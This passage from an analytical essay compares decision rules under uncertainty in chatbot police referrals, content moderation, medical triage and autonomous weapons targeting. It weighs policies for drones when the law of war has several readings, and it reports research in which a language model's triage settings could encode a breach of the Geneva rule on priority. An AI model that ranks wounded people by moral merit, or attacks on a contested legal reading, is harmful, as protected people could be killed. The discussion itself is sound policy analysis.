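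A low threshold raises serious objections. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and some who have violent thoughts but no plans might stop seeking help if they expected a police visit. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm campaigning against OpenAI, quotes the company's argument that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Most referrals would also concern people who were never going to attack anyone. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 alarming accounts a year, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. A test that catches nine of the ten and wrongly selects 5% of the others would refer nine attackers and about 500 other people.

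Those referrals could still be worthwhile by the formula. If failing to refer an attacker is 100 times as bad as a needless referral, the cut-off is about 1%, and nearly 2% of the people referred would be attackers. But this assumes that the police could usually prevent the attack and would treat the other 500 people reasonably. Sending armed officers to a distressed teenager's home could do much more harm than the ratio allows for.

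OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no earlier figure for comparison but plans to publish regular reports from early 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Outsiders can't judge whether the company's new threshold is too low or still too high without knowing how many of the people referred posed a real danger. OpenAI is also adding responses short of a police referral. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information that could be misused when recent chats show warning signs, and that it may end conversations that fixate on violence.

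### Correcting mistakes

Mistakes in content policy can be corrected in ways that targeting mistakes mostly cannot, chiefly because a platform can restore a post. The user who posted the Al-Shifa video got it back within about three weeks, though by then it had probably lost much of its value as news. The Board also had to intervene, because software had rejected the user's appeal to Meta. The Board can hear only a tiny share of such cases. In December 2023 Human Rights Watch identified six patterns of undue restrictions on pro-Palestinian content, including removed posts and suspended accounts, and found at least 100 instances of each.

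The Board also publishes its reasons and relies on its earlier decisions. In both Gaza cases it cited its ruling on a video of Armenian prisoners of war, so users and Meta's lawyers can roughly predict how it will treat the next video of captives. No comparable public record shows how armies have decided cases like the electrician's. However, Meta can reject the Board's general recommendations, and it refused to publish even the number of groups in each tier of its secret list.

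Meta can rewrite a rule in days, whereas states may take decades to amend a treaty. That helped the hostages' families, but it also lets the company change rules without explaining them. In 2026 it restricted posts about "antifa", a loose left-wing movement, if the posts contain "content-level threat signals". The Intercept (2026) reported that Meta hadn't explained what those signals were and didn't answer when asked whether it had discussed the rule with the Trump administration.

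Police referrals have fewer of these safeguards. OpenAI can revise its criteria quickly, but it can't undo a police visit or a failure to warn. It also doesn't publish reasoned decisions showing how it applies the test. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company is also contesting a demand from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the attack (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

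## Priority and emergency in medical triage

Triage means sorting patients by priority when staff can't treat everyone at once. After a train crash, for example, two paramedics may face a hundred casualties and have no time to examine each one thoroughly. Emergency services therefore agree on a crude rule beforehand and train their staff to apply it without much discussion.

### Sorting casualties with START

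One of the most widely used rules is Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, or START, which dates from the 1980s. It lets a responder sort a patient in under 60 seconds, as Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, explain. Each patient gets a coloured tag: green for minor injuries, yellow for those who can wait, red for immediate treatment, and black for the dead and those beyond help. For adults, the steps are:

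1. Ask everyone who can walk to move to a collection point, and tag them green.
2. Check whether each remaining patient is breathing. If not, open the airway. Tag the patient red if breathing starts and black if it doesn't.
3. Count the breaths of patients who were already breathing. More than 30 a minute means red.
4. Press on a fingernail and let go. If the colour takes more than 2 seconds to return, circulation is poor and the patient is red.
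5. Give a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". A patient who can't follow it is red, and one who can is yellow.

The cutoff for a red tag, more than 30 breaths a minute, does not mark any important change in the body. A frightened man with a broken leg may breathe 31 times a minute and get a red tag, while a woman who is bleeding internally may breathe 28 times and get a yellow one. *Development and validation of SALT Triage method*, which tested a similar rule, describes eight gravely injured patients whom nurses tagged yellow because their pulse, breathing and consciousness did not yet show how badly hurt they were.

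START also changes whom responders try to help first. Doctors ordinarily treat the most severe cases first, but in a disaster, as Wisnesky and colleagues put it, they try to do the most for the largest number. A patient who isn't breathing gets a black tag, even though a hospital team might have revived her, because the time spent on her could save two others. Whoever adopts START makes that choice in advance for the paramedic at the scene.

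### How often the tags are right

Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, collected studies of START and its rivals. One rival, SALT, has responders control heavy bleeding, open airways and give antidotes before they assign a tag. The results vary enormously:

| Study | Correct tag | Priority too high | Priority too low |
|---|---|---|---|
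| START, pooled estimate from several studies | 73% | 14% | 10% |
| START, 148 people hurt in a Californian rail accident | 45% | 53% | 2% |
| START, 125 patients in a 2019 study | 36% | 7% | 57% |
| SALT, in the same 2019 study | 52% | 22% | 26% |

In the studies behind the pooled estimate, accuracy ranged from 27% to 99%. Some of that variation comes from differences between responders and between disasters, but some comes from researchers using different reference standards to decide which tag was right. Ranking the systems on these figures would therefore be rash.

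These error rates can still be compared with the rates hospitals tolerate. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* reports that routine practice aims to keep the share of patients given too low a priority under 5% and the share given too high a priority under 35%. The first limit is stricter because missing a dying patient is worse than hurrying a healthy one. START's pooled result is well within the 35% limit but exceeds the 5% limit.

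The best evidence for a crude triage rule comes from people with no medical training. In an Italian trial that Wisnesky and colleagues describe, 400 non-professional first responders sorted 30 casualties on paper. Those who had just learned START tagged 94% correctly, against 60% for the others. Errors by those who hadn't learned it would have caused 458 preventable deaths in 6,000 cases, compared with 91 for those who had. Experienced doctors would presumably gain less from the rule.

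Staff can agree on a triage score and still be wrong. *Validity and reliability of the South African Triage Scale in prehospital providers* found that South African ambulance crews agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71, but produced the wrong score 43% of the time, so they were making the same mistakes. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* found poor agreement on a locally modified version of the scale (0.60 on a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha). Agreement fell to 0.47 when the researchers reduced the levels to high and low urgency, which means staff disagreed even about this broad distinction.

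### Ventilators and crisis standards of care

In the spring of 2020, American hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators. Most states had, or hurriedly wrote, crisis standards of care, which are plans for rationing treatment when an emergency overwhelms hospitals. A governor or state health department usually activates these plans. Idaho's health department activated its plan statewide in September 2021, when COVID-19 patients filled hospitals there.

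All the American triage plans drop first come, first served and favour the patients most likely to survive intensive care, according to *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*. The plans estimate survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with more points for worse function. The scores are based on measures such as blood pressure, blood oxygen and creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. A higher total, up to a maximum of 24, predicts a higher risk of death.

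A 2020 model policy from the University of Pittsburgh, which many hospitals copied, turned the score into a rank. Fewer points meant a higher priority:

| SOFA score | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 6 | 1 |
| 6–8 | 2 |
| 9–11 | 3 |
| 12 or more | 4 |

The policy then added 2 points for a major illness likely to shorten the patient's life, or 4 if death was likely within a year. Patients with 1 to 3 points formed the top group. A patient with a SOFA score of 5 and healthy kidneys would get 1 point. Suppose another patient is identical except for long-standing kidney disease, which raises his creatinine enough to add 2 to his SOFA score. His score of 7 gives him 2 points. If the triage team also counts the kidney disease as a major illness, the same disease counts against him twice, giving him 4 points and moving him to the second group.

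Kidney failure is more common among Black Americans, so this scoring was unlikely to affect all racial groups equally. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients at Yale's hospitals had greater odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients with COVID-19, but no significant difference in how many died in hospital. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a much larger study of 166,751 intensive care patients, in which SOFA predicted more deaths among Black and Hispanic patients than occurred.

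If a Black patient with a SOFA score of 8 is as likely to survive as a white patient with a score of 7, the score is miscalibrated. A triage plan that ranks them by score will sometimes send the ventilator to the person less likely to live, which defeats the plan's purpose. Calling this a mistake does not require settling a moral dispute, although people disagree about the remedy. Some researchers have proposed a modified SOFA score.

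During a COVID-19 surge, one hospital system scored 498 intensive care patients in case it had to ration care, under a plan meant to save both lives and years of life. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* reports that nearly twice the proportion of Black patients as of other patients were placed in the lowest priority group. Better data could correct a biased forecast of long-term survival, but they can't establish whether a patient expected to live 30 more years should come before one expected to live ten.

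Disability groups had already objected to the plans on related grounds. Alabama's 2010 plan appeared to let hospitals deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia. The federal civil rights office took up complaints, and in April 2020 Alabama agreed to stop using those criteria. Pennsylvania revised its plan the same month, and in August Utah stopped considering long-term life expectancy. These changes left short-term survival as the main criterion, which has broader support but still disadvantages people whose disability makes them more likely to die in hospital.

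### When a pregnancy complication becomes an emergency

One American law uses the word "emergency" to define when a hospital must treat a patient, and another uses it to define when a doctor may. The federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) of 1986 requires nearly all hospitals to stabilise anyone who arrives with an "emergency medical condition". In 1989 Congress removed the word "active" from "active labor" in the act's title. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026), it did so to cover emergencies such as early labour, ectopic pregnancy and fetal loss.

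After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, many states banned it, with exceptions for medical emergencies. The wording differs:

| Law | Danger that counts |
|---|---|
| EMTALA | Serious jeopardy to health, serious impairment of bodily functions, or serious dysfunction of an organ |
| Texas ban | Risk of death, or serious risk of substantial impairment of a major bodily function |
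| Idaho ban | Death |

Suppose a woman's waters break at 17 weeks. The fetus can't survive, and if she waits, she may lose her uterus to an infection and could, less probably, die from it. Her doctors agree on all of this. The Biden administration read EMTALA as requiring them to offer an abortion. The Texas ban probably allowed one. In Idaho, whether an abortion was legal depended on how likely death had to be before an abortion would "prevent" it.

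In polling cited in KFF's *Emergency Abortion Care to Preserve the Health of Pregnant People*, 86% of Americans supported access to abortion in pregnancy-related emergencies. But hospitals had to decide what counted as an emergency, and Forsyth, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EMTALA and Emergency Care for Pregnant Patients*, describe "significant uncertainty" about how to obey both EMTALA and state abortion bans. In Texas, a doctor who performs an illegal abortion can go to prison for life, while the patient bears most of the harm from waiting. The doctor therefore has reason to demand much more certainty than the patient would want, even if both interpret the exception the same way. KUNC (2024) reported that Idaho's hospitals flew more patients out of state while the state's ban applied to emergencies in early 2024.

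Federal courts have not resolved whether EMTALA overrides state abortion bans with narrower emergency exceptions. The Biden administration issued guidance in 2022 that it does, and sued Idaho, according to *Supreme Court Allows Emergency Abortions in Idaho but Leaves Litigation Unresolved*. A federal appeals court barred enforcement of the guidance in Texas because EMTALA "does not govern the practice of medicine", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Federal guidance on stabilizing emergency abortions can't be enforced in Texas*. The American Health Law Association's *U.S. Supreme Court Permits Emergency Abortion Care in Idaho for Now* (2024) explains that the Supreme Court restored an order protecting emergency abortions in Idaho in June 2024 but dismissed the case without deciding the main question. The Trump administration dropped the suit in March 2025 and later withdrew the guidance, according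 to the timeline in the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine's *Medical Emergencies & Access to Abortion Care*.

The states did more to clarify their own laws. Physicians for Reproductive Health notes that in April 2025 an Idaho court broadened the exception to that state's abortion ban to cover patients who faced a real risk of dying sooner without an abortion, even if death was neither imminent nor assured. The Texas Supreme Court said in 2024 that the danger need not be imminent, and the legislature wrote this into the Life of the Mother Act in 2025. Both states rejected the idea that a doctor must wait until the patient is nearly dead, much as defenders of the last-chance test reject the idea that a state must wait until the missiles are about to launch. The medical version is easier to accept because acting early harms no outside party, unless the fetus counts as one. Those who passed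 the bans believe it does, and the dispute over the bans is about that question.

Clearer wording in the law has not settled how emergency rooms act. In June 2026 Lynn Callaway filed a federal complaint alleging that two emergency rooms near Austin had refused to treat her miscarriage although she had an infection. She got the drugs she needed after four days. *Hospitals denied miscarriage care despite clarification to abortion ban* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that her doctor told her emergency staff "have to be damned sure that it's an actual miscarriage". Texas doesn't ban the removal of a fetus that has already died, so if the allegation is right, the staff's doubt was partly about whether hers had. The ban still affected how sure they wanted to be. The Act moved the legal line but kept long prison sentences for doctors who misjudge it. *These Texas doctors want to make sure people know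 their abortion rights* (Aldridge, 2026) reported that in October 2026 advocates were still trying to publicize the Act.

### Algorithms set to decide like a particular medic

Through its In the Moment programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to build triage software for cases in which experts disagree, without looking for one correct answer. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) takes its method from medical imaging, where radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. Researchers accept a program's line if it falls within the spread of the experts' lines.

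The analogy is imperfect because a line can be drawn between two radiologists' lines, but a medic with one tourniquet must choose which patient gets it. In practice the programme matches an algorithm to one person at a time. Researchers give a medic a series of hard choices, measure her tendencies, and set the algorithm to share them. Triage professionals then see unlabelled decisions by the matched algorithm, an unmatched one and a human, and choose which decision-maker they would let decide for them. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states the hypothesis that people will delegate more readily to software that decides as they do.

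Setting a model's decision-making tendencies was fairly easy. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes 62 triage scenarios that each tested an attribute such as fairness, risk aversion or sticking to protocol. The researchers described the attribute to a language model and told it to score high or low. To make the answers more stable, they sampled the model five times with each instruction, then counted choices made under the wanted instruction as votes for an answer and choices made under the opposite instruction as votes against it. Llama 2 13B, a small model that is now very old, picked the intended answer about half the time without instructions. With this method it did so 83% of the time for high settings and 86% for low ones. The researchers had designed the intended answers to be obvious to humans, so the results show that the method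 can set a model's tendencies, but not which settings are best.

Evidence that matching earns trust came later. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) report that a trial with 32 participants found no significant link between matching and trust. After revising the scenarios, they found a link for one attribute, the wish to save as many lives as possible. They found a link for a second attribute, concern for patients' later quality of life, only after rescoring the same data by a new method, which makes that finding weaker.

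The most favourable results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a study of 64 military medical staff by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. When forced to choose, participants preferred the matched algorithm to the unmatched one 85% of the time. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by the contractor Kitware, 85% is also the target for the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. But the correlation between matching and trust was only about 0.23, so matching accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. People could also be expected to prefer decisions like their own, and the study did not measure the preferences of patients, who have more at stake.

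### The Geneva rule on priority

Two of the four attributes that McVay and colleagues measured were how much a medic favours patients from her own unit and how much she favours patients who weren't to blame for what happened. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 rules out both preferences in deciding which wounded soldiers to treat first, since "only urgent medical reasons" justify priority. Additional Protocol II has a similar rule for conflicts with armed groups, and it covers civilians too. If one of the electrician's bombs wounds him and two soldiers, and his wounds are the most urgent, the army's medic must treat him first.

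Some attributes therefore do have a right answer. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a language model choosing between an injured thief and a less badly injured person who had tried to stop him. The model treated the thief first by default, but treated the other person first when set to reward moral merit. On a battlefield, that setting would encode a breach of the Geneva rule, no matter how many medics shared the preference or trusted the result. The researchers were measuring these tendencies, not recommending them, but anyone who fields such a system would have to lock some of the settings. Others could stay adjustable, such as whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current one.

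Article 12 is unclear when the patient in the most urgent need is also the one least likely to live. START gives that patient a black tag, which is compatible with Article 12 only if "medical reasons" include the chance of survival. Most military doctors would say that they do.

### What targeting could borrow

Because states published their ventilator plans, disability groups could force changes before hospitals had to ration. An army could likewise publish the interpretation of direct participation in hostilities programmed into its systems, without revealing what its sensors can detect. Many crisis plans also give the decision to a triage officer who isn't treating any of the patients, so the bedside doctor is free to argue for her own. In targeting, the equivalent would be an official outside the unit requesting the strike.

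Triage is also repeated. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* (Shaltout, Elbadri et al., 2025) cites a review in which a second sorting at the hospital corrected a significant share of the mistakes made at the scene. A targeting system could check again just before each attack that a person still meets the definition, but mistakes could not be corrected after the attack.

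Borrowing from triage stops working where it depends on a shared aim. Casualties want the paramedic to find them, and they walk to the collection point when she calls. Bomb-makers who learned that a drone attacks anyone assembling explosives within a kilometre of a road would work farther from the road. Because nearly everyone wants the casualties to live, researchers can also check a triage rule against who survived, but no later event will show whether the electrician was a lawful target. The abortion exceptions are closer to his case than START is, because doctors can agree completely about the patient and still not know whether the law lets them act.

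## Ways to act when the law has several readings

A doctor who doesn't know whether the law permits an abortion can telephone the hospital's lawyer. A drone over the electrician's yard needs its answer before take-off, so the army that sends it needs a policy for cases in which the law has more than one reading. There are six main candidates. Suppose the drone has established beyond doubt that he is assembling bombs for the group's general stock, beside the road where other people will plant them:

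| Policy | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| Follow one state's reading | Treats him as a target if the state is the United States; spares him if the state follows the ICRC |
| Follow the most protective reading | Spares him |
| Act only where every admissible reading permits it | Spares him |
| Weight the readings | Treats him as a target if the broad reading has enough weight |
| Let each operator set its own reading | Treats him as a target if the drone is American, but not if it belongs to an ally that follows the ICRC |
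| Refer the case to a human | Waits, then follows whichever reading the human holds |

### Follow one state's reading

A state has to apply the law as it understands it, and its soldiers already follow that reading. If its drones follow it too, its courts can judge people and machines by one rule. But the state can choose the reading that suits it, and the people it may kill have no say in the choice.

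Even a single state may have several readings of the law. From late 2023 the American aircraft carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower* and its escorts spent months fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, in the Red Sea. Kathy Paradis, the ships' legal adviser, writes in Articles of War's *Legal Interoperability Lessons from the Red Sea* (2026) that the American services understood "imminent threat" differently, although the same standing rules bound them all. They also differed over what counts as a "unit", which matters because the rules let a commander defend the whole unit, even when its ships are hundreds of miles apart. Confusion about who could attack targets ashore delayed action. The delays caused no military casualties, but Paradis warns that such disagreements could eventually lead to deaths.

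Encoding would at least force the services to settle these differences before deployment. The result would be no less self-interested, and it might not last. Schmitt cautions in *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (Articles of War, 2024) that states' legal positions can change, "sometimes rather precipitously". A system should therefore record the date of the reading it follows as well as the state that holds it.

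### Follow the most protective reading

Sparing the electrician is lawful on every reading, and an army can spare him without conceding that the law requires it. *Multi-National Operations, Unity of Effort, and the Law of Armed Conflict* describes how coalitions commonly impose law-of-war requirements as policy, so members can follow a rule they don't think binds them.

This policy puts the army's own soldiers at greater risk, because they have to use the road. The added risk is smaller than it looks, though. Schmitt notes that all states regard an arms factory as a military objective, and a bomb workshop presumably counts as one. On either reading, the drone could destroy the workshop at night while the electrician was at home. If he slept beside the bombs, his death would count as civilian harm, which the army would have to weigh against the value of destroying them. Troops could also arrest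 him, or shoot in self-defence if he was about to set off a bomb. But the army gives up the option of targeting the man himself, whose skill may matter more than his stock of bombs. Some soldiers may die because of that, and a government that chooses this policy should admit it.

An enemy that knows the threshold can also exploit it. Under the ICRC's reading, the group could protect its bomb-makers by having them build only for stock and never telling them about a planned attack. Keeping the threshold secret would help little, since a group that loses some bomb-makers and not others will probably work out the pattern. Evasion also hampers the group, because a bomb-maker who doesn't know about tomorrow's convoy can't adapt a bomb to its vehicles. The American reading has the same problem, since a bomb-maker can respond to a proximity condition by moving.

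### Act only where every reading permits it

It isn't always clear which reading is the most protective. Under the first-shot view of armed conflict, a captured pilot is protected as a prisoner of war, but the sailors in her country's navy are exposed to attack. A system can avoid ranking the readings by checking each act against both. It would treat the pilot as a prisoner of war, which both readings allow, and attack the navy only if both allowed it.

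The difference can matter on land as well. Suppose an ally accepts the broad reading of bomb assembly but holds that people forced to help insurgents are still protected from attack, while the ICRC's reading can expose them to it. If insurgents force a villager to act as a lookout, a drone that followed the ICRC's reading would spare the electrician but might attack the villager. A drone that attacked only when both readings allowed it would spare both people.

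Goddard (2017), in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, describes a similar option for coalitions, in which the most restrictive member's position determines each rule. In theory, everyone then follows the same rules, and no member can regard anything the coalition does as unlawful. But a member may have to forgo an attack even when no state that objects to it would be responsible for it, and members can still interpret the shared rules differently.

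If a system may act only when every listed reading of the law permits it, adding a reading can only reduce what the system may do, so one eccentric reading could stop nearly everything. This policy also fails where doing nothing may be unlawful. For example, if a state bans an abortion that federal law may require, the doctor can't satisfy both readings by waiting. The policy is better suited to decisions about attacks, because the law seldom requires an attack.

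### Who decides which readings count

The deploying state's lawyers will usually draw up the list of admissible readings, or the software's designers will if the lawyers don't realise that there is a choice. A coalition can take the list from its members' positions, but allies tend to think alike, so it may leave out readings that the rest of the world takes seriously. There is no agreed international list. UNIDIR's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, includes long-standing disagreements over interpreting IHL among the points of divergence on autonomous weapons.

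A few tests would remove the worst candidates. A reading should have published reasons, and someone should have held it before the case arose. The secret opinion on the boat strikes fails the first test while it stays secret. A state should also accept its own reading when an enemy applies it. If it wants to attack people who assemble bombs near a road, it should accept that an enemy may attack its civilian contractors for assembling munitions near the front. The ICRC's and the American readings of bomb assembly both have published reasons and long predate any new deployment, so omitting either would need a good explanation. Whoever compiles the list should record why they excluded a reading, because excluding one can decide the electrician's case just as choosing one can.

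### Weight the readings

Weighting the readings gives a widely held one more influence than an eccentric one. If Dworkin was right that legal questions have correct answers, the weights could represent how likely each reading is to be correct. But nobody can check such weights against results, and counting supporters is easy to manipulate. If three allies copy the same manual, it isn't clear whether their reading should count once or three times.

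Averaging can also produce a rule that nobody holds. Suppose three allies all apply the ICRC's three requirements for direct participation to the same man, and each thinks that he fails a different one:

| | Enough harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus | Lawful target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ally B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ally C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each requirement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

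A system that weighted the allies equally and decided each requirement by majority vote would treat the man as a lawful target, even though all three allies say he isn't.

Averaging the allies' final answers avoids this, since all three are "no". With a cut-off of 0.9, such a system would attack only if readings with more than 90% of the weight permitted it, so any reading with at least 10% could block an attack alone. This is probably the best version of weighting, because it works much like a requirement of unanimity, except that fringe readings cannot block an attack alone. But there would still be a dispute over whose reading gets at least 10% of the weight, instead of over whose belongs on the list.

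The system should also keep the weights it gives the legal readings separate from its factual probabilities. As the earlier calculation showed, a blended score of 0.5 may reflect a split between the readings, in which case gathering more facts won't help.

### Let each operator set its own reading

Coalitions already allow members to follow different readings. A NATO member can agree to an operation but attach a caveat, a formal statement of what its own forces won't do. *Regulation of the Use of Force in Military Organization and Coalition Forces* (Fermann) measures these caveats against the coalition's rules of engagement. Staff often record members' positions in a matrix, and national officials known as red-card holders can veto missions on their state's behalf. *A Foreign Perspective on Legal Interoperability* (Larkin and Bartels, 2020) argues that expecting allies to share one interpretation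 of international law is as unrealistic as expecting them to share one brand of ammunition.

The best reason for caveats is that each state answers for its own forces. In *Jaloud v Netherlands* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of Dutch soldiers in Iraq to the Netherlands, although a British headquarters had operational control of them. Caveats also reflect how much a state fears an adverse ruling. As Goddard points out, the European Court's judgments bind the states concerned, while the findings of the UN Human Rights Committee don't.

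Software could make caveats more precise. Allies may agree to attack members of an armed group without specifying who counts as a member or how sure they must be, but a machine needs both specified. Carswell identifies three debates that matter especially to people who draft rules of engagement: where fighting ends and law enforcement begins, who belongs to an armed group, and when civilians lose their protection. A useful matrix for machines would need an entry for each.

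The electrician's life would then depend on whose drone was overhead, and a commander could choose which one to send. An ally that wouldn't attack him could pass his location to the Americans. The Convention on Cluster Munitions addresses a similar problem by letting a member fight alongside a non-member that uses these weapons, but barring the member from expressly requesting them when it alone controls the choice of munition. Allies could likewise agree that if their own reading of the law protects someone, they won't hand him over to a partner as a target.

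Shared systems make this harder. If one ally's sensor finds the electrician, another's software classifies him and a third's missile kills him, a matrix of national positions doesn't show whose reading should have applied. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* poses the legal "nationality" of an autonomous system as a research question. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* raises the strategic concern that visibly different national rules would give adversaries "a map of where the alliance hesitates".

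Caveats can still work if states set them and lock them for the mission. If each drone's crew could change the setting, the electrician's protection would depend on which crew was on shift.

### Refer the case to a human

Referral allows someone to consider facts that the designers didn't foresee. There is also a legal argument for not settling everything at launch. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, characterising the target legally and identifying the particular person or object. Because the duty concerns the actual target, nobody can discharge it in full when they activate the weapon. Some verification must therefore take place after a commander's pre-take-off approval, though a human doesn't have to perform every part of the duty.

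Referring a decision to a person also changes how a mistake does harm. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, explains that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it.

There may be too little time for human review. If an explosive drone is 50 seconds from a ship whose missiles need 40 seconds to launch and reach the drone, the reviewer has ten seconds, including the time it takes to notice the alert. No lawyer can resolve the meaning of "imminent" in that time, so the navy has to define it beforehand and leave the reviewer, at most, a question of fact. In the electrician's case there is more time. He works in the same yard every day, so the armed drone can hold fire while a reviewer considers the question.

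Reviewers may also approve by habit. If 19 of every 20 recommendations are sound, a reviewer who approves all of them is right 95% of the time and has little reason to look closely. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) call the extent of such deference an open question. They cite one study in which members of the public trusted highly trained humans over highly trained AI, but trusted poorly trained AI over poorly trained humans. In another, national security experts were less likely to start military action when AI had done the intelligence analysis. Neither experiment tested people who had to approve many recommendations during a night shift.

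An army could test its reviewers by mixing in invented cases where the law clearly forbids an attack. It could also make them record a decision before they see the machine's. These checks would expose carelessness about facts and settled law, but they can't show whether a reviewer was right about the electrician, because his case depends on which reading of the law applies. Referring it without telling the reviewer which reading to use only passes the dispute to a more junior person.

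### Whether a human should decide even if machines do better

Shany and Shereshevsky offer a reason for human control that doesn't depend on accuracy. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons follow the law at least as well as soldiers. Since the law of war never requires an attack, a soldier may always decline to shoot. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers, although shooting him would have been lawful.

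Shany and Shereshevsky argue that an autonomous weapon cannot choose restraint and could end up using all the force the law allows against every lawful target it finds. This would take away the attackers' freedom to refuse, along with any hope among the people attacked that someone might do so. They regard both the freedom and the hope as part of human dignity. They accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh this loss, and that a machine able to show restraint would weaken part of their case.

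Whether an autonomous weapon uses all the force the law permits depends on its settings. An army can set a weapon well below the legal maximum, and a drone that spares everyone protected under any admissible reading of the law is already more restrained than American law requires. A designer could add soldiers who are bathing or half-dressed to the list of people to spare. But Orwell showed mercy without such a list, and restraint set in advance can't cover mercy that depends on noticing something nobody expected.

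Shany and Shereshevsky's point about hope is less convincing. A weapon that randomly spared one lawful target in 20 would leave its targets some hope, yet hardly anyone would think it respected their dignity. If human choice matters, it is presumably because a person can respond to reasons. Shany and Shereshevsky ask for less. They include mercy shown on a whim, and they think decision-support tools leave enough choice as long as the operator can formally refuse. By that standard, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name and has never refused one is exercising the relevant freedom, which would be little comfort to the people named.

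The remaining argument is a good reason to let humans veto attacks, but not to let them order attacks that the machine's settings forbid. An officer who overrides a protective setting to attack the electrician is adopting the broader reading of the law, not showing mercy beyond what the law requires, as Orwell did. If a system refers such cases to a human at all, that person should be able to cancel an attack that the settings allow, but widening the settings should require approval from whoever chose them.

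### What legal alignment leaves open

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing AI systems to follow the law and to use legal methods when a rule is unclear. It describes the choices a designer faces, including which jurisdiction's law to apply, which areas of law to include, whether to read rules by their wording or their purpose, and how strong a guarantee of compliance to demand. The proposal covers AI in general and does not specifically address targeting.

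They list law's ambiguous and contested nature as an open question. Their partial answer is that any rules written in ordinary language have the same problem, and that law has better tools for managing it than AI companies' own principles do. Legal systems have rules about who may make and change rules, courts that follow precedent, and established methods of interpretation.

Those tools help much less with the electrician. Courts seldom review targeting, so there is little precedent on bomb assemblers. Reading the rule by its purpose doesn't settle it either, because the ICRC emphasises sparing the population while American lawyers emphasise letting armies fight effectively. Choosing a jurisdiction would settle it, but it means following one state's reading. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that choice. Rewriting the rule until models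 apply it consistently, as He and colleagues did, might only make them agree on a reading that some authorities reject.

Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with the law as a lower bound, necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. Where the law is contested, where that bound lies is also in dispute. A system can still be stricter than any one state requires, as the protective policies are. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that AI agents might adopt human agents' duty to seek clarification from the people they work for. This is useful provided the question goes to a senior lawyer before the mission and not to a reviewer during it.

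### Targeting, content policy and triage compared

The six policies don't cost the same in every field:

| | Targeting | Content policy | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reverse a mistake? | Not a death | Usually, though a restored post may have lost its news value | Often, if staff reassess the patient in time |
| Time available | Seconds for an incoming missile; days or weeks for a bomb-maker under surveillance | Seconds for automatic removal; weeks for some appeals | Under a minute at a crash; hours or days for some rationing decisions |
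| Aims | Opposed: the target hides | Mixed: some users evade the rules | Mostly shared, though patients compete for scarce care |
| Who wrote the rule | States, in treaties they interpret for themselves | The company, partly using government lists | Doctors and health departments; legislators for abortion |
| Appeal | None before an attack; perhaps an inquiry afterwards | To the company, then in a few cases to the Oversight Board | Reassessment; complaints about a plan rarely help a patient in time |
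| Default in doubt | Treat the person as a civilian | Meta removes unclear references to designated groups | Hospitals tolerate more patients ranked too high than too low |

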